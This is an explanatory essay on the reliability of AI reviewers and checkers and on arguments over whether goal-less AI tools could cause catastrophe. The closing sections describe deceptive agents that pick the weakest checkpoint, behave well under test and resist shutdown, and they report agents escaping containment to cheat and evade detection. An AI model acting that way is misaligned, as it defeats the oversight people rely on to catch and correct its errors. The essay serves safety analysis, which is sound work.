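AI reviewers often use other software, and they can trust it too much. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool* with 916 pairs of functions written in C and C++. Each pair contained a function with a known security flaw and its corrected version. They gave AI models notes that supposedly came from a code-analysis program and asked them to judge whether each function was safe.

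Some notes were false. False assurances claimed that a flawed function contained a safety check it lacked, and false alarms claimed that a corrected function lacked a check it contained. Compared with true notes about the same parts of the code, false assurances reduced the share of flaws that models detected by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy.

The difference makes sense because an alarm prompts the model to search for the supposedly missing check, which it then finds, while an assurance prompts no search. People using automated aids make a similar mistake when they miss a problem because no alarm has sounded. A false assurance is more dangerous for security than a false alarm, because it can leave a flaw in place rather than just waste a programmer's time.

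Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Checking each note against the code in a separate step and then showing the model which notes were false worked better. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. The gain for a second model was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The models were given only single functions, so they might do better with a whole program and the ability to run it.

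### Judging research proposals

Besides finding flaws in code, which are either there or not, an AI reviewer may have to judge whether a plan is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

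At first, the researchers hardly agreed. When one preferred a proposal to another on the same question, researchers outside that person's discussion pair shared the preference only 53% of the time. Discussion alone did not raise this figure, but it reached 68% for judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about after the discussion. The test includes only the 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores matched the confident researcher's preference in about 77% of these.

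The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it in 60%, with a margin of error of about ten points. Baig and colleagues could not distinguish any other model's result from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, and two others scored near chance.

One cause was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 chose the researchers' favourite in 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same test, it chose the favourite in only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which both answered the same question. Removing the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Some models also changed their estimates by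 up to 25 points when the order of the two proposals was reversed.

The researchers' preferences may also be wrong. The researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, or six minutes each, plus an hour for discussion. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so a model could lose points for disagreeing with the researchers even when it was right.

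Another comparison was more favourable to AI. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several AI models scored 72 research ideas from 12 fields. GPT-6 Astra's scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.57 among the experts themselves. The ideas came from six systems, so they may have varied more in quality and been easier to rank than the proposals in TASTE. GPT-6 Astra also agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another on soundness, which is the quality a reviewer most needs to judge, and it had helped to generate all of the ideas it was scoring.

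Models do much better when they can see the results of their choices. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight AI research problems and measured how much computing they needed to reach a given score. Another AI system ran the experiments they designed. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert on each problem. Unlike the models in TASTE, it could try an idea, see the score and try something else. Success on problems with a measurable answer is therefore weak evidence that an AI reviewer can judge a proposal whose value may not be clear for years.

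### Mistakes that reviewers share

Two AI systems can make the same mistake because they learned from much of the same text, or because a developer built both from the same model. If a false claim appears on thousands of websites, the model that writes an answer and the model that checks it may both have learned the claim. Using a checking model from another company helps only partly, since companies train their models on overlapping data and sometimes on text that other models wrote.

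MINT's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues in which AI models used as checkers often missed flaws they shared with the model they were checking. The checkers were activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about what is happening inside another model. The researchers took one model fixated on Italian food and another fixated on military submarines, and turned each into an oracle. Each oracle detected the other's fixation but often missed its own. A test with 20 models that each had a secret word gave the same pattern. The researchers planted these quirks on purpose, so the experiment does not show how common shared flaws are in ordinary use.

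Adding reviewers helps less when they miss the same errors, as happened in Panko's teams of spreadsheet inspectors. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of errors, half because no copy of the same model can detect them and half by chance. A second copy would reduce the share of missed errors to about 5.3%, and no number of further copies could reduce it below 5%.

Suppose a person checks the work after the first AI reviewer and misses 40% of errors, regardless of whether the AI caught them. Together they miss 40% of the 10% that the AI missed, or 4% of all errors, which is better than any number of copies of the AI could do. In practice, people and AI find some of the same errors difficult, so the figure would be higher. Even so, adding a mediocre reviewer who makes different mistakes can catch more errors than adding many excellent ones that make the same mistakes as the first.

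People cannot read everything, but if they read only the outputs on which AI reviewers disagree, they can miss errors that none of the reviewers can detect. They also need to read a random sample of the outputs that every AI reviewer approved. Effective challenge requires that somebody have the authority to stop the process if they find a problem.

That sample may have to be large. If 2% of outputs are wrong and the AI reviewers miss 5% of those, about one approved output in 1,000 is wrong. A person who reads 300 approved outputs and recognises 60% of errors has about a 16% chance of finding an error. Reading 3,000 would raise the chance to about 83%.

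## Arguments over whether AI without goals can cause catastrophe

Errors that checkers miss have usually lost people money and have sometimes killed people. No computational tool has yet caused a catastrophe, which here means millions of deaths or damage from which a society cannot recover, so the debate over whether capable AI without goals could cause one rests mostly on argument. Karnofsky made a detailed case in 2012 for AI that only gives answers, but people were already debating whether such AI would be safer.

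### Karnofsky's case for tools

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised researchers who expected a future AI, far more intelligent than people, to reshape the world in pursuit of some goal, and who hoped to make it safe by giving it the right one. Karnofsky thought this plan would end in disaster more than 90% of the time, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

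Karnofsky preferred tools such as Google Maps, which leave the action to the user. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong action first, but it would have no reason to trick anyone. Safety was supposed to come from this lack of motive and from the user considering the options before acting. The user's review depends heavily on understanding the display, which Karnofsky assumed would be transparent and easy to use.

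He did not expect people to review everything indefinitely. For example, if a tool needed more data, people could skip reviewing some of its proposed steps for collecting it once those steps had proved to work. This is sensible, but past success in routine cases may be little evidence of how the tool will handle an unusual one.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once thought the distinction between tools and agents might explain why so few experts worried about AI. He had since concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise and had begun to support work on the risks. He did not say that he now considered tools as dangerous as agents.

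### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute that Karnofsky was criticising, replied that explaining a plan to the user was not trivial. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend moving a pawn, but the full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. An AI might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people might be unable to check for themselves how the protein would fold.

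If a designer tells an AI to prefer plans that people understand, the AI may choose explanations by their effect on the reader, which means choosing ways to influence someone. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide. The answer scores well because the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing.

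Yudkowsky thought a tool might still be the best design, but that making one safe would take much the same expertise as making an agent safe. He also doubted that software naturally waits for approval. A car's stability control, for instance, intervenes without the driver's approval.

His point about explanations matters less when people can check an answer without understanding it. A laboratory can make the protein and test it on cells. It matters much more for a plan that nobody can try on a small scale, because the explanation may be the only thing people can check.

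### Why tools become agents

Even a safe tool might not remain a tool for long. Early readers of *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* pointed out that anyone with a powerful tool could easily turn it into an agent and would have good reasons to do so. The writer Gwern Branwen develops this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

One reason to drop human review is speed. If review takes half the time of each trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double a firm's speed, and a competitor that drops the review will be far ahead. People can also become the weakest part of the process. In chess tournaments for people assisted by computers, the human players at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, their mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games.

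Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to look up and which experiments to run learns faster than one with a fixed set of data. He thinks keeping a person in charge of a tool gives little lasting protection, because as people trust the tool more, they check its answers less, even answers they could understand.

Later events have supported both sides. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note that a language model trained only to predict human text is not directed towards a goal. Such models acquired very broad abilities, which fits Karnofsky's view that intelligence does not require goals. Developers then trained them to follow instructions and connected them to software that let them act, much as Branwen had predicted.

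### Separate AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed dividing the work among many systems. He described a future in which companies provide AI services such as translation, engineering design and the development of further services. Some of the services are agents, such as self-driving cars, but each has a limited task.

Safety is supposed to come from these limits, from testing each component separately, and from having independent systems criticise one another's work. To design a bridge, for example, one system might turn a conversation into a specification, another generate designs, and others simulate them and look for faults. People would need to understand what they had asked for and the options they received, but not how each system worked internally. Drexler accepts that these safeguards are not enough to prevent enormous problems,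 because people can want things that harm them.

Drexler also suggests a way to stop an AI adviser from manipulating its users. Suppose plan A would earn a company $10 million and plan B $8 million, but the director is 50% likely to follow A and 90% likely to follow B. An adviser trained to get the best results will recommend B, because B's expected gain is $7.2 million and A's is $5 million. It could do even better by pressing the director to agree. If developers instead train the adviser to assume that the director will follow its advice, it compares $10 million with $8 million and recommends A, and persuasion adds nothing to its score. But Drexler warns that competition may favour advisers that tell people what they like to hear.

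Dividing up the work can also cause errors in how one part uses another's output. British officials, for example, misread correct figures from their rail franchise tool. A chain of AI services could fail in the same way even if each service passed its own tests.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, wants to build powerful AI that has no goals. He launched the organisation LawZero in June 2025 to develop it, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent, but could only estimate probabilities and would not prefer one outcome to another.

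One part of the system, the world model, generates theories that explain the available data. It gives more weight to theories that are short and fit the data well. Another part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose ten years of records contain no financial crash. One theory is that crashes never happen, and another is that they happen in one year out of ten. If the two seemed equally likely beforehand, the second theory still has a 26% probability afterwards, because ten years without a crash are not very unusual under it. The estimated chance of a crash next year is therefore 2.6%. A system that used only the best-fitting theory would estimate zero.

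Averaging helps only if the world model has generated the right theory. If it never generated the theory that crashes happen, its answer would also be zero. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a real system could only approximate the calculation, and that researchers had so far tried the methods for generating theories only on much smaller problems.

Safety in this design comes mainly from training the AI to be honest about its uncertainty and to have no goals. Bengio and colleagues also call it a core safety requirement that people understand why the AI gives an answer. Users could ask for more detail about any step, but many answers would still be hard to interpret, like an expert's quick intuition.

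Understanding matters less if the system works as a guardrail for agents, estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate exceeds a limit. People would still have to set the limit and decide what counts as harm.

Bengio and colleagues warn that even an AI without goals could cause catastrophe by making confident but wrong predictions when the stakes are high. A correct prediction can also do harm by causing what it predicts. If depositors see a forecast that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Bengio and colleagues would avoid this by asking the AI what would happen if its answer had no influence, but that answer might be wrong once depositors have read it.

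Someone could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and acting on the answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues formally that the predictor need not become an agent by itself, but adds that people could still use it as part of one. *AI Safety* (2026) describes such a system, in which a separate program might propose installing a software patch. The predictor would forecast the consequences, and another layer would check them against safety limits before allowing the installation.

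### The argument from ordinary tools

Much of this debate is about what a very intelligent system might try to do. A different argument starts from the record of spreadsheets, risk models and accounting systems, which do not try to do anything:

1. Simple tools are often wrong.
2. People miss many of the errors.
3. People give a tool more authority as it appears more reliable.
4. Many people share the same tools, so they can all be wrong at once.
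5. Therefore, capable AI could cause a catastrophe without having any goals.

There is strong evidence that large spreadsheets are often wrong, but it does not establish an error rate for capable AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described AI performance as "jagged" because systems that could answer expert-level science questions still failed at some simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture. Newer models may no longer make those mistakes. But as long as performance is uneven, success at a hard task will be a poor guide to whether a system can do an easier one.

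People miss many errors when they check alone, as the experiments on spreadsheets and AI advice showed. But several people usually check for errors before an important decision. Five independent checks that each miss 40% of errors would together miss about 1%. Real checks tend to miss the same errors, so the true figure would be higher. Some checks, such as a computer's check of a formal proof, are also much more reliable than a human reader.

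People do not always give more authority to a more reliable tool. Some doctors, for example, ignored AI advice that would have improved their diagnoses. When people do give it more authority, they are usually right to. The argument for catastrophe holds only if authority grows faster than reliability, or spreads to situations in which nobody has tested the tool. A power company might use a forecasting system successfully on thousands of ordinary days, then rely on it just as much in the worst cold spell in 50 years.

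The mortgage ratings of 2007 showed that people who share a tool can all be wrong at once. But sharing a tool also means that once one user reports a fault, the developer can correct it for everyone.

A shared tool can do harm even when every answer it gives is right. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of navigation apps that make traffic worse. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city by two routes, each with a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. If half the drivers take each route, the journey lasts 65 minutes. The city then opens a shortcut that lets drivers take both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. An app correctly shows each driver that this is the fastest way, but when all 4,000 take it, the journey lasts 80 minutes.

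Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The premises imply that mistakes will be common and sometimes widespread, but most widespread mistakes do not kill millions of people. The argument also needs the premise that someone will use an unchecked output for a decision that can do irreversible damage on a huge scale before anyone notices the error. This premise has much less evidence behind it than the other four.

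### Fewer errors per output, but more errors

More use of a better tool can increase the number of errors that people act on. In this invented example, an organisation replaces a tool with one that is ten times as accurate, uses it 20 times as much, and checks it far less carefully:

| | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Errors | 20 | 40 |
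| Share caught | 60% | 5% |
| Errors left | 8 | 38 |
| Errors left per 1,000 outputs | 8 | 1.9 |

Each output from the new tool is about four times as safe, but nearly five times as many errors remain. Part of the increase comes from the higher volume of output. Even if staff still caught 60% of errors, 16 would remain, compared with eight before. They would have to catch 80% to get back to eight.

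Whether the organisation is worse off depends on the damage the errors cause. If each correct output is worth $100 and each missed error costs $5,000, the organisation's net gain rises from about $59,000 to $1.8 million. But if one missed error in 1,000 causes a disaster that no amount of profit can reverse, the chance of at least one disaster rises from 0.8% to 3.7%.

### A shared failure in infrastructure or finance

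A single fault has already caused widespread failures. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. A program that should have rejected the update let it through because that program was faulty too. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand.

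Finance has precedents too, including the mortgage ratings. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because its software sent orders by mistake. Branwen argues that high-speed trading firms cannot keep many people in the process, which makes it hard to step in when something goes wrong. Knight's software placed the orders itself, so the case illustrates the danger of removing people more than the danger of trusting advice.

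A catastrophe would require a failure that spread further and lasted much longer. Suppose most of a continent's power companies used the same AI to forecast demand, and it underestimated demand during a severe cold spell. Each company would have too few power stations ready and would expect to buy electricity from its neighbours, which would have none to spare. The blackout might kill many people, but to kill millions it would probably have to last for weeks and cut off water, fuel and communications as well. Large blackouts have happened many times, but one on this scale caused by a shared forecast is conjecture.

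### Wrong advice in a military crisis

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov later explained that he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles, that ground radar had detected nothing, and that he did not fully trust the system because it was new. An officer whose system had been accurate for 20 years might have been less willing to doubt it.

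Drexler thinks leaders will keep control of strategic decisions, because these usually allow more time than aiming a missile and because AI can suggest options without choosing between them. But he also writes that a leader under time pressure could choose quickly and instinctively from a menu of "presumably excellent" options. The leader's choice gives little protection if every option is based on the same false report of an attack.

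False alarms have happened before, and crews have killed people after misunderstanding what they were seeing, as when a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A nuclear attack launched on mistaken computer advice is conjecture. Several people would have to accept the advice, and some of them might doubt it, as Stanislav Petrov doubted a Soviet missile warning in 1983. But this route to catastrophe needs the fewest steps, because the weapons already exist and a single decision could kill millions.

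### Plans that nobody understands

People have often acted on calculations they did not understand, as some investors did when they bought complicated mortgage securities. With AI, people could do the same with much larger plans. A government might ask an AI how to cool the climate by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and receive hundreds of steps that each seem reasonable. Specialists could check the steps in their own fields without anyone understanding how they all interact.

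Planning also involves searching for the best option, which can turn a rare error into a likely one. Suppose an AI compares 1,000 plans for a large project. It correctly estimates that 999 of them would save up to $100 million each. The other seems to save $120 million, but only because the AI has overlooked a way it could fail disastrously. The AI recommends this plan because it has the highest estimated savings. Testing a random sample of the plans would probably not reveal the problem, since only one in 1,000 is dangerous.

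Carrying out a plan in stages would help if the damage appeared early enough for people to stop. If it appeared only after decades, they would be relying on a complex design that nobody had been able to test, which was Karnofsky's worry. This route is the most speculative, because its precedents involve far smaller plans and no government is known to have staked a whole society on a computer's plan that no person understood.

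### Why past losses stayed limited

Decades of faulty calculations have caused no catastrophe, which is a good reason for some scepticism that AI without goals could cause one. JPMorgan made a record profit in the year of its trading loss, and Public Health England found its missing Covid-19 cases after about a week. The error at the Post Office lasted for years and did terrible harm to those affected, but it did not threaten the whole country. People could usually fall back on other records, other suppliers or their own skills.

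This history makes frequent catastrophes unlikely but doesn't rule out rare ones. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of getting through 60 years without one. At 1% a year, it would be about 55%. The annual chance may also change, because losses will be harder to contain if staff forget how to work without AI or if the other suppliers all use the same model.

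### Errors that do not look for weak checks

An accidental error is easier to stop than an agent that wants to avoid being caught. Suppose a company has three checkpoints, which catch 50%, 90% and 99% of errors, and each piece of work passes through one of them at random. An accidental error gets through about 20% of the time. A deceptive agent that knew these rates could send its work to the weakest checkpoint and get through half the time. It could also behave well during tests, or try to stop people from switching it off, whereas a faulty spreadsheet does no further harm once people stop using it.

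Some of the difference between a flawed tool and a deceptive agent disappears when people or software select among many outputs. A search can favour plans whose flaws its scoring method does not detect. Companies that compete for users may keep the version of an AI whose wrong answers people like best. People can also exploit a tool's weaknesses for profit, as critics accused banks of doing with credit ratings. But a deceptive agent may look for a way around a new check, while a flaw in an existing plan stays the same.

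### The harm that better tools prevent

The example with 38 missed errors leaves out what people would do without the new tool. If they needed all 20,000 answers and got them from the old tool, they would miss 160 errors even if they still caught 60%. Refusing the better tool would then do more harm than adopting it. Refusing a warning system that raised fewer false alarms than the one Petrov was watching could also do more harm than adopting it.

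This is a strong argument for using better tools, but a weaker one for checking them less. The organisation in the example could spend some of its extra $1.7 million reviewing the outputs that could do the most damage. The comparison also counts all errors equally, though a society may cope more easily with 160 small errors spread over a year than with 38 that affect every hospital on the same day.

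### Are agents the larger danger?

AI agents have recently done things that no spreadsheet could do. In September 2026, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks while trying to evade detection. He wrote that they had also coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks.

Agents are probably a larger danger than tools for the worst outcomes, such as human extinction, because an agent can keep pursuing a harmful goal while people try to stop it. The smaller danger from tools may still deserve attention, especially if better checking would reduce it with little effort. The two dangers also overlap. An agent can act on its own mistaken predictions, and a person who approves its actions without reading them is relying on unchecked output, as the physicists in Panama did. Careful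 review would catch some of those mistakes, but it would be much less reliable against an agent that was deliberately hiding what it did.
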